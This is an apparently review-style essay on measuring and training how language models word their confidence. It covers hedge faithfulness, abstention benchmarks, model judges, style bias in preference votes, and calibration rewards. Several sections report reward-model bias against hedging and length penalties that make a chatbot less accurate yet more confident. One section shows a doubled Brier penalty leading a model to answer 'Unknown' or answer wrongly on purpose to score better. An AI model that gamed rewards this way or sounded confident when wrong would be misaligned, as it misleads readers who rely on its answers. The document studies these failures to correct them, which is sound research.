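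A model whose wording is independent of its confidence doesn't always score the baseline of 0.5, although the 2026 review says it does. If a model gave every claim a decisiveness of 0.5, the gap between decisiveness and confidence would be at most 0.5, and 0.25 on average across the bands. Its cMFG would be 0.75, higher than any result in the 2024 experiment, though its wording would carry no information about its confidence. Choosing decisiveness at random between 0 and 1 would score about 0.67. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could therefore come from better-placed hedges or from more of them. To tell which, a developer should also report the correlation between decisiveness and confidence, which is zero for random wording and can't be calculated for uniform wording.

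### Whether hedges keep their meaning

cMFG scores hedges by how people interpret them, so a model that consistently used "perhaps" for claims it was nearly sure of would score worse. A developer could correct for this by replacing the model's "perhaps" with a word that conveys near-certainty to readers. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 question sets to see whether models use hedges that consistently. They told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain, then calculated its average confidence in the sentences containing each hedge. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

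The meaning of a hedge shifted between tasks. When Liu and Cohan used a hedge's average confidence to predict the model's confidence in new sentences from the same question set, the typical error was 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. For sentences from a different question set, it was 0.12 to 0.29. The increase is evidence that meanings shift, since some error would remain even if every hedge had a fixed meaning, because a model's confidence varies among sentences with the same hedge. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so an estimate of a hedge's confidence level based on trivia could be badly wrong for science questions.

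Within each task, the average confidence associated with each hedge also varied little from hedge to hedge. Liu and Cohan divided the standard deviation of these averages by their mean and got 0.08 to 0.29. If a model's hedges averaged 0.8, a typical hedge would differ from that average by only about 0.06 at the lowest of these figures. The researchers argue that the models' confidence didn't cause this, since it generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task. But if most sentences were near the top of that range, the hedges' averages would be too, so the models' high confidence may still explain some of the similarity.

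Most models ranked their hedges in a fairly similar order across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan removed unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, but stayed at about 0.78 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For most of these models, whether a sentence has a hedge is probably a more dependable signal than which hedge it has.

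Liu and Cohan told four models that they had good access to their own uncertainty, a prompting technique known to raise cMFG. The models' hedges became even less distinct, and for one Llama model the spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13. A developer who looked only at cMFG could therefore mistake a general increase in hedging for a better match between words and confidence.

### How often models answer when they should abstain

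A model can also show uncertainty by declining to answer. The best-known measure of this comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models can't search the web, and the instructions tell them to answer only if confident because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The test's *hallucination rate* is

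incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

In other words, it is how often the model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a fully correct one. The firm revised the question set in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. On the new set, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. (These are the rates with the Gemini models at high effort and the others at maximum effort.)

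The table shows how often a reader would get a wrong answer, leaving aside partially correct ones. This differs from the rate, which can be 50% without half of a model's answers being wrong.

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
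| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |

Claude's figure of 65% is calculated from its hallucination rate and its net score of 48, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude answers more questions correctly than either Gemini model, but any answer it gives is much more likely to be wrong, which matters to someone who can't check it. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error would do. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

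The test can't distinguish a guess from a misconception held with complete confidence, so the rate doesn't strictly measure how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, though people often describe it that way. The rate also depends on which questions the model fails to answer correctly. A model that answers more questions correctly may fail mainly on those where a wrong answer seems convincing, which makes it harder to tell when to abstain.

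More importantly for presentation, the rate doesn't measure wording. Under the grading rules, a response counts as not attempted only if it gives no answer, so a wrong answer that opens with "I'm not sure, but" counts as incorrect. A model that hedged all its wrong answers and none of its right ones would be far more useful to readers than a model that gave the same answers firmly, but both would have the same rate. The rate is also a poor guide to how often a chatbot makes mistakes in ordinary use, where it can often search the web and isn't instructed to abstain.

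Developers can change this behaviour quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the earlier question set, OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The November results show that the rate can also rise again from one version to the next.

### Using a model in place of readers

Measuring readers' confidence is slow and expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to simulate a reader. The model has to predict how people who don't know the solution would react to the answer. Grading answers against a known solution is usually easier for a model. When Steyvers and colleagues had both people and a model grade 336 trivia answers, the grades agreed on 97% of them.

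Models can judge fairly well how decisive simple hedges sound to people. Yona and colleagues added hedges such as "highly likely" to 100 answers and asked Gemini Ultra to rate how decisive each answer sounded. Its average rating for each hedge generally agreed with the probabilities that people in a survey had given the same phrase. But the test covered only averages for explicit hedges, so it doesn't show that the model would react as people do to length, layout or citations. It probably wouldn't for citations, since Hou and colleagues' model judges favoured varied sources much more strongly than human researchers did.

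Models can also react to labels that have nothing to do with the content. In one test in *The Silent Judge* (2025), a model chose between two stories, one labelled as written by a human and the other as written by a language model. GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when it had the human label and 62% when the researchers swapped the labels. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 83% and 61%. In a second test, with responses instead of stories, the same swap changed the figures by only 4 to 6 points, so a judge's bias on one kind of text may not predict its bias on another. People react to such labels too, but no human readers made the same choices, so we can't tell from these results whether people react as strongly.

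Asking a judge which cues it uses is an unreliable way to find such biases. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures separately whether a model can identify a relevant cue and whether the cue changes its decision. For instance, a model might correctly name the source with the better record, yet make almost the same choice when the two sources' records are swapped. The benchmark therefore changes one cue at a time while keeping the rest of the scenario fixed, much like the experiments that measure cue weights in people.

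A model judge may also detect errors that the intended readers would miss. If it gives less confidence to wrong claims for that reason, its AUC will be higher than that of readers who have only the presentation to go on. Telling the judge to consider only the wording may not fully prevent this. It is better to test the judge on pairs of answers that differ in one fact but not in presentation, like the two paragraphs on sotorasib. If it rates the correct version higher, it is using information that the intended readers lack.

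Even a judge that perfectly predicts readers' average confidence will make the Brier score look too good, because real readers differ in how confident they are. Suppose half the readers in (c) were 10 points more confident than the average and half were 10 points less. The average confidence in each answer would stay the same, but the average Brier score would rise from 0.21 to 0.22, because the variance in readers' confidence adds to the average squared error. According to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, models often judge more consistently than people, so running the same judge several times is unlikely to reproduce this spread.

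Before relying on a model judge, a developer can collect human confidence ratings for a few hundred answers and run the weight regression on both the human ratings and the judge's. If the judge gives citations twice the weight that people do, its scores will favour presentations that add citations, even when its ratings correlate highly with theirs overall. The answers people rate should include right and wrong ones in every style being compared, and the developer should collect a new sample whenever the style changes substantially.

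## Finding where training rewards presentation for its own sake

Like a model that only evaluates answers, a reward model stands in for human judges, but its biases do more damage because developers train the chatbot to get high scores from it. If confident or long answers score slightly higher whether or not they are right, the chatbot learns to write them. To prevent this, a developer has to find out which surface cues raise the score, then check that removing the reward for one cue doesn't increase the reward for another.

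### How far votes favour style

On Chatbot Arena, as on Search Arena, users vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots. The ranking gives each chatbot a strength, chosen so that the difference between two strengths predicts how often one beats the other. The site's operators later added style to the calculation, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + Σ *γ* × style difference

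The style features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The difference in each feature is (A − B) / (A + B), where A and B are the two answers' values, put on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 20-token answer than in a 500-token one.

Length had a coefficient (*γ*) of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If the coefficients are all per standard deviation, a length advantage of one standard deviation would win an otherwise even contest about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, which means much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers.

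Controlling for style moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, while the leader, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first. Those models are out of date, but Arena, as the site is now called, still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

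Tone affects votes too. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to label the tone of each chatbot's responses. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral responses lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Controlling for tone and emoji lowered the rank of some models, including an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Arena said Meta had customised this version "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

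These votes record which answer people preferred, not which they trusted. The analysis is observational, and LMSYS warns that length may go with quality, as when an answer sets out its reasoning, so some of the 0.249 length coefficient may reflect better answers. Style control corrects only the ranking, so a developer who trains on the raw votes still rewards length.

### How training magnifies a small preference

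A lead of 56 votes to 44 looks too small to matter, but training can turn it into a near-universal habit. A reward model that learned from such votes would score the longer answer 0.249 points higher. Reinforcement learning then looks for the highest average score, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The size of that penalty depends on a number called *β*. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, set out, the best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

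starting probability × exp(score / *β*)

Suppose the starting model writes a shorter and a longer version of the same answer equally often. With *β* at 0.1, the fully trained model would write the longer version 92% of the time. With *β* at 0.02, the odds of it writing the longer version would be about 250,000 to 1. The training experiments below used both values. Real training usually stops short of the best solution and often rescales the scores, so this calculation illustrates the mechanism rather than predicting a particular result. The reward model adds the same small bonus every time, even though raters disagreed in 44 cases out of 100.

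Correct answers also earn a bonus, often a larger one. But a chatbot can earn it only when it can find the right answer, and it can make almost any answer longer or more confident. So on questions it can't answer correctly, it may only be able to improve the presentation.

More votes of the same kind don't necessarily solve this. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many different reward functions can explain the same set of choices. If the confident-sounding answers in the data are usually right, the choices fit a reward for accuracy and a reward for sounding confident equally well.

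### Which cues raise a reward model's score

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared model and human preferences on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. For each feature, they used 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrite the result to weaken it again. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both versions, accidental changes from rewriting were less likely to look like effects of the feature. Three people judged each pair. The researchers also tested four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, and three chatbots acting as judges.

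The models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations across the five features, and in more than half of those for jargon and vagueness.

The 89.5% figure is weak evidence of a fault in the reward models, because people who judged the same pairs favoured structure about as often. On structure, the models' choices differed from people's in about 15% of pairs, a lower rate than for any other feature. The figure also doesn't show that the models amplified a preference in their training data. Annotators there chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, but answers in those natural pairs also differed in content, which would dilute any effect of layout.

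Jargon gives better evidence that reward models exaggerate people's preferences. Annotators had chosen the answer with more jargon only 54.4% of the time, but the reward models preferred it far more strongly. On average, people slightly disliked the five features (a correlation of −0.12 between a feature's presence and their choices), while a reward model favored them (+0.36).

None of those features is confidence, which Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested directly. They took right and wrong answers to reasoning and knowledge questions and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some of them. A good reward model, they argue, should rank the four kinds of answer in this order:

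right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five reward models broke the last part of this rule by scoring direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the researchers hedged only the right answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. A chatbot trained on such scores would have a reason to drop hedges from its wrong answers, where readers need them.

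Fein and colleagues also tested length, using school mathematics problems. They compared each wrong answer with a concise right answer (171 words on average) and a padded one (477 words). An older reward model chose the concise right answers no more often than chance but often chose the padded ones, which suggests that it was responding to length. Several newer models, trained to resist padding, too often chose concise wrong answers over padded right ones.

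The bias against hedging was fairly easy to reduce. The researchers found the direction in each reward model's activations that separated hedged from direct wording, and subtracted it. Afterwards, each model preferred direct wording on questions where it had ranked the right answer first, and hedged wording where it hadn't. The reward models therefore contained information about correctness that the bias had masked. In a related test with labels of low, medium and high confidence, the same technique raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model. For another, removing the whole direction lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, so the strength of the correction has to be adjusted for each model.

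A chatbot may not respond to the incentive that a biased score creates. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a deliberately bad reward. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost 1 for contradicting it, and could earn up to half a point more for words that express certainty. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 exam questions was 0.097 before training and 0.103 after. This difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.38), so the experiment doesn't show the calibration collapse that the paper's title claims.

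It doesn't show that such training is harmless either. The training was short, and the model already corrected planted errors in two of three sampled prompts beforehand. Sahoo also measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer letters, while part of the reward acted on wording, so a model could learn to sound certain without those probabilities changing much.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

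Lamparth and colleagues measured stated confidence instead, and tested what happens when a developer corrects a bias. They trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against one of the reward models in Fein and colleagues' study, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers, and training made the ones with above-average scores more likely. To discourage long answers, the researchers subtracted *λ* points from an answer's score for every 100 tokens. They did four training runs at each *λ* value (0, 4 and 8), and each run lasted 600 steps.

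They then tested the chatbots on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on TriviaQA, where the chatbots had to produce their own answers and state how likely each was to be right. They also challenged the chatbots' answers to see how often the chatbots abandoned correct ones.

| Measure | Before training | *λ* = 0 | *λ* = 4 | *λ* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
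| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the chatbot also became less accurate at trivia and slightly more confident. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this and called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, in which correcting one bias redirects training towards another feature that the reward model scores highly.

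At the strongest penalty, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43. The fall in accuracy accounts for 15 of those points and the rise in confidence for the other 4. Readers would therefore see the chatbot give wrong answers much more often, without any drop in its stated confidence.

The researchers' explanation is that reward models give hedged answers lower scores and a length penalty removes hedges, leaving more assured text. That fits Fein and colleagues' results, but this experiment didn't measure hedging or test whether confidence had begun to affect the score more. The penalty might have harmed the chatbot's recall in some other way that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. Results also varied widely between repeated runs. At the strongest penalty, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy was 29% to 52%. The experiment used one small chatbot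 and one reward model, so it shows that substitution can happen, but not how common it is.

### Why a fixed test set can't show the shift

Developers usually check a reward model by counting how often it scores the better answer higher in a fixed set of answer pairs. But during training, the reward model has to score the chatbot's answers, which keep changing.

A simplified version of Lamparth and colleagues' proof shows why this matters. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations, and a correction removes length from the sum. In the test set the three are unrelated. In the chatbot's own answers, length has a correlation of *r*₁ with confidence and *r*₂ with quality. After full training, the correction will have changed the chatbot's averages by

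change in confidence = −*r*₁ / *β*

change in quality = −*r*₂ / *β*

If the chatbot's longer answers contain more hedges, *r*₁ is negative and the correction makes it more confident. If its longer answers are also better, *r*₂ is positive and quality falls. Neither correlation appears in the test set, so the corrected reward model gets the same test results whether it will improve the chatbot or harm it. Neither adding more test pairs of the same kind nor grading every test answer perfectly helps.

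If a fixed test's answers come from the starting model, a developer can still reweight them to estimate the effect of training, but the estimate becomes unreliable when the trained chatbot writes answers that the starting model rarely would. Fixed tests are also useful for a first selection of reward models. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on such a test had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with the resulting chatbots' performance.

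Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested a published correction for length bias. Across a whole set of general prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares answers to the same question, and within questions, three of the four newer reward models ended up with a stronger bias than before, this time against long answers. The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution.

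### An audit with paired answers

Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring the answers that a chatbot writes after training on the corrected reward. They would track correctness and at least length, confidence and sycophancy, whichever of these the correction targeted. Combined with the paired answers that Bharadwaj and Fein used, this gives a practical audit:

1. **Build the pairs.** Collect questions with known answers. For a right and a wrong answer to each, write two versions that differ in one cue, such as direct and hedged, short and long, or prose and list. Put both versions through the same rewriting process and have people check that the claims haven't changed.
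2. **Score them.** Record how often the version with the cue wins, separately for right and wrong answers. Also record how often a wrong answer with the cue beats a right answer without it. Collect people's choices on the same pairs for comparison.
3. **Train briefly.** From the same starting model, run short training with the original reward and with the corrected one, several times each. A cheaper substitute is to generate many answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score. Repeat with a starting model from a different family.
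4. **Re-measure every cue.** Have the resulting chatbots answer new questions, and grade the answers with a method that doesn't share the reward model's instructions. Compare accuracy and all the cues between the two rewards.
5. **Vary the correction.** If accuracy falls, try the correction at lower strengths. If a weaker version improves on the original reward, the first attempt was too strong. If none does, the cue was probably carrying real information about quality.

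The second step needs a fairly large sample. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on a win rate is about 10 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 5.

The fourth step should also examine right and wrong answers separately, which goes beyond the averages that Lamparth and colleagues track. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time and hedges 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, or 19% of all its answers. If training makes it hedge 19% of both right and wrong answers, the average stays the same, but readers can no longer use hedging to judge which answers are more likely to be wrong.

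A developer should also report the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling *β*, so a change in behaviour might come from the new scale rather than from removing the bias. Even if an audit finds no bias, the chatbot may have picked up a habit that the audit didn't measure.

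### When length and structure help readers

Some of the preference for length and layout is reasonable. Numbered steps are easier to follow than a dense paragraph, and the extra length of a worked solution makes it easier to check than a bare result. Training with a reward that ignored these differences would produce worse answers.

Attempts to correct reward models have already led to overcorrection. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs of answers in which the one with the unwanted feature was marked as worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large improvements on jargon and vagueness. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure, where the models had already matched people's taste. The newer reward models that mark down correct answers for being padded also overcorrect.

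Fein and colleagues set a more sensible target. A reward model can take length into account, but length alone shouldn't make it prefer a wrong answer. By that standard, a developer can use layout to choose between two equally accurate answers. Training would still encourage lists in both right and wrong answers, so a list would reveal nothing about reliability. That does little harm if readers value lists only for convenience, but experiments haven't yet established how much lists increase readers' trust.

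Length needs more caution, because Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Asking raters separately how useful an answer is and how likely it is to be correct would help distinguish a feature's benefits from undeserved trust. If fuller explanations raise the usefulness ratings but don't change how likely raters think wrong answers are to be correct, they are safe to reward.

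Hedges need different treatment because the reward for a hedge has to depend on whether the answer is right, as in rewards designed for calibration. A fixed bonus pushes a chatbot to hedge either everything or nothing, depending on whether the bonus is for hedges or direct wording.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI describes its Model Spec as its formal framework for how models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The default behaviours in the first version, listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, included "Express uncertainty" and "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (March 2026), Guo and Wolfe described the document as a "north star" that covers honesty, factuality and style, and introduced tests of how well models follow it.

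A general instruction such as "Express uncertainty" doesn't settle how an answer with a 60% chance of being right should sound. The less guidance a specification gives on such cases, the more an answer's presentation depends on what training happens to reward.

The openly available reward models that Fein and colleagues tested would discourage a chatbot from expressing uncertainty. OpenAI doesn't publish its own reward models, so these results don't show that the company trains against its stated aims. But they are a reason it needs to check whether its models' hedged answers are wrong more often than their unhedged ones.

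## Training the wording of confidence

Reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, so a developer who wants doubtful answers to sound doubtful has to counteract ordinary preference training. Changing the chatbot's instructions takes the least work. The developer can also leave the chatbot unchanged and rewrite its answers. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, takes more work to set up. Reinforcement learning takes the most, because the model has to write many answers to each training question. The methods can rank differently by how much computation they need once the system is in use. A fine-tuned model hedges without extra computation, whereas a rewriting system that relies on 20 sampled answers has to generate them every time.

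### Prompting

In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues measured how well the wording of 16 models followed their internal confidence, using a score called cMFG, which is about 0.5 for a model that never hedges. Over ten question sets, the models averaged 0.36 to 0.54 when not asked to express uncertainty, and 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each set. The researchers also tested five of the models with 12 strategies that were more elaborate, including worked examples, step-by-step instructions and personas. These raised a model's average by at most about 0.08, and none worked across every model and question set.

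MetaFaith then introduces a method of the same name, which uses one language model to write instructions for another. The instructions draw on metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. They describe the second model as highly aware of its own confidence and ask it to hedge precisely when it is unsure. This improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple prompt 83% of the time. The method requires no training, and one prompt works for every subject.

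The prompt does lower accuracy. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, tested a version of it on four small open models, and accuracy fell by 3 points in one and 4 points in the others. One possible reason is that a model told to attend to its doubts declines some questions it would have answered correctly.

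The gain also depended on the metric. For Qwen3-8B, cMFG fell from 0.53 to 0.51, while a revised version, cMFG*, rose from 0.54 to 0.63. With the same prompt, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since superseded, scored 0.61 and 0.70 on cMFG*. Both scores are below the 0.75 that a model can get by giving every claim the same middling hedge. Prompting takes little enough effort to try first, but a better score doesn't show that the hedges fall on the right claims.

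### Rewriting the finished answer

Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration (RALC), the system that Yeh and colleagues built, decides how confident an answer should sound before a language model rewrites it. Suppose 14 of 20 sampled answers name KRAS G12C as sotorasib's target. RALC then takes four steps:

1. It represents the model's confidence as a beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. This curve has parameters 14 and 6, so its mean is 14/20, or 0.70.
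2. It corrects the mean using graded answers. If answers at 0.70 have been right 55% of the time, the mean becomes 0.55. The parameters still add up to 20, so they become 11 and 9.
3. It searches a list of hedges, each with its own curve, for the 30 whose means are closest to 0.55. From these it picks the five whose whole curves match best.
4. It gives the five hedges and the original answer to a language model, which rewrites the answer to convey that level of confidence without changing its meaning.

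To build the list, the researchers collected hedges ranging from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt" and put each into 20 sentences that nobody could check, such as "The movie is good." Three small language models rated how confident each sentence sounded, three times each. This gave up to 180 ratings per hedge, and the curve shows their average and spread.

RALC did better than asking the chatbot to hedge when unsure, and better than giving the rewriting model the target curve without the list. The version without the list preserved the meaning of the answers equally well, but its wording followed the target less closely. When the correction in step 2 came from a different question set, RALC with sampled answers still reduced calibration error by 30% to 62%.

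Those results come from language models acting as readers. The three models that rated the hedges also judged the finished answers, so RALC chose its wording based on ratings from the same models that evaluated it. Their ratings had a correlation of about 0.85 with people's ratings of a separate set of statements, which is reassuring for common hedges. But the researchers also told the models to score unhedged sentences near 100. If people trust unhedged sentences less than that, the original answers were less overconfident than they appeared, and RALC had less to correct.

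### One hedge, several meanings

Yeh and colleagues use curves because people interpret the same hedge differently. Suppose half of a chatbot's readers take "I believe" to mean 40% and half take it to mean 80%, and answers with this hedge are right 60% of the time. The average interpretation, 60%, is perfectly calibrated, but the readers' average Brier score is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by ignoring the hedge and assuming even odds.

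A developer should therefore prefer hedges whose meaning readers agree on. RALC doesn't quite do this, because it chooses a hedge whose spread resembles the spread of the model's confidence. When the confidence comes from 20 sampled answers, the parameters always add up to 20, however much readers disagree about what the hedge means.

Yeh and colleagues' faithfulness score is based on how far the truth would change readers' beliefs, and it gives more weight to beliefs that readers share. A confident error scores worse if everyone understood the wording in the same way. This weighting helps find the most misleading answers, but a developer who trained on the score could improve it by choosing ambiguous hedges. The researchers intend the score only as a diagnostic.

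Putting a number beside a hedge, as in "probably (about 60%)", would leave less room for interpretation, though people also find it hard to reason with numerical probabilities.

### Fine-tuning on hedged examples

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer can estimate the model's confidence in its own answers, add matching hedges and train the model on the hedged answers. The model also learns whatever else the examples have in common. Eikema and colleagues' Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), published in 2025, builds its examples from sentence templates. When Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model this way and asked about a film, one answer was 'It is quite likely that the producer of "Compliance" is unknown to me.' The hedge expresses doubt about the model's ignorance instead of about an answer.

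FUT lowered accuracy from 55% to 38% in Qwen3-8B and from 49% to 32% in Qwen3-1.7B, but left it unchanged in the other two models. Imitation also handles numbers poorly, because if the example states a confidence of 0.70, standard fine-tuning doesn't treat 0.71 as a smaller mistake than 0.10. A reward can be set higher for closer numbers.

### Rewards that include a scoring rule

In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), Damani and colleagues combined a point for a correct answer with a penalty taken from the Brier score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared this reward with several others. If the model states a confidence of *c*, the reward is

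1 − (1 − *c*)² if the answer is right

−*c*² if the answer is wrong

| | States 95% | States 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.9975 | 0.64 |
| Wrong answer | −0.9025 | −0.16 |

The penalty for a wrong answer is more than five times as large when the model states 95% confidence as when it states 40%. If the model is right on 40% of questions of a given kind, stating 95% earns an average reward of −0.14, while stating 40% earns 0.16, the highest average any stated confidence can earn. If the reward depended only on correctness, the stated confidence would not affect it.

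Tan and colleagues connect such rewards to a quiz with penalties. A right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. Suppose the examiner draws *t* at random, with low values more likely than high ones (a density of 2(1 − *t*)), and the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above *t*. Its average score then equals the reward above. A model that states 40% would answer 64% of the time. Averaged over all draws of *t*, it would earn 0.64 points if its answer is right and lose 0.16 if it is wrong. The reward therefore prepares the model for readers who need different levels of certainty before they act.

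A scoring rule can also favor deliberately wrong answers. Under this reward, a model that states its true chance *p* of being right averages *p*², so a higher chance of being right always raises its average reward. If the developer doubles the penalty, the average becomes 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. At 40%, an honest attempt averages −0.08, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0, so the model scores better by answering wrongly on purpose. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that is always wrong and always states zero confidence gets a perfect score.

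Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with these rewards. Each reading question in the table was missing two randomly chosen source passages, so some questions required knowledge that the remaining text didn't supply.

| Reward | Reading, easy | Reading, medium | Reading, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
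| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 31.7% | 29.2% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell on the reading questions, most sharply on the hard ones, where giving up is most advantageous. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The same reward did no visible harm on BigMath, so a developer who tested it only on that dataset would have thought it safe.

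Removing the incentive to give up doesn't guarantee that training will go well. The hybrid reward gives *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. It meets all of Tan and colleagues' conditions for removing that incentive, yet accuracy on hard DeepMath questions fell from 41.9% to 29.2%.

The choice of reward also affected whether models were overconfident or underconfident. Those trained on correctness alone were the most overconfident. The ordinary Brier reward penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally. The hybrid reward penalises wrong answers given with near certainty much more heavily (−2.05 for a wrong answer at 95% confidence, compared with −0.90 under the Brier reward), and models trained on it tended to be less confident. That bias might be justified in a medical chatbot, if its developer first checked for lost accuracy.

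In these experiments, each answer had one confidence score. LoVeC, a 2025 method for long answers, has the model add a score to each sentence. Tan and colleagues describe a reward of ln *c* for a factually correct sentence and ln(1 − *c*) for an incorrect one, where *c* is the confidence score. A false sentence at 95% loses 3.0 points, and one at 40% loses 0.5. In a paragraph on sotorasib, the model could then give 95% to the sentence stating the year of approval and 40% to the one naming the mutation. The developer also has to reward useful content, since the model could otherwise do well by writing only obvious sentences.

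### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

Liu and colleagues' 2026 method also scores each sentence, but mainly against the model's internal confidence. It adds a reward for judging its own performance well. Training works as follows:

1. The model first learns from 1,800 examples to follow each sentence with a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. It writes 32 answers to each training question. Another model checks each sentence against the sampled answers, and the level of agreement gives the internal confidence.
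3. The faithfulness reward is 1 minus the average squared gap between stated and internal confidence. It has 12 times the weight of the reward for a correct answer. Smaller rewards cover factual calibration and format.
4. The researchers ask the model how well its stated confidence matches its internal confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compare its reply with the share of sentences in which the two are less than 0.1 apart.
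5. If the answer's faithfulness is above average for its group, they multiply its lead by 1 + *Z*, where *Z* is 1 minus the squared error in the model's self-judgment. Answers below the average stay as they are.

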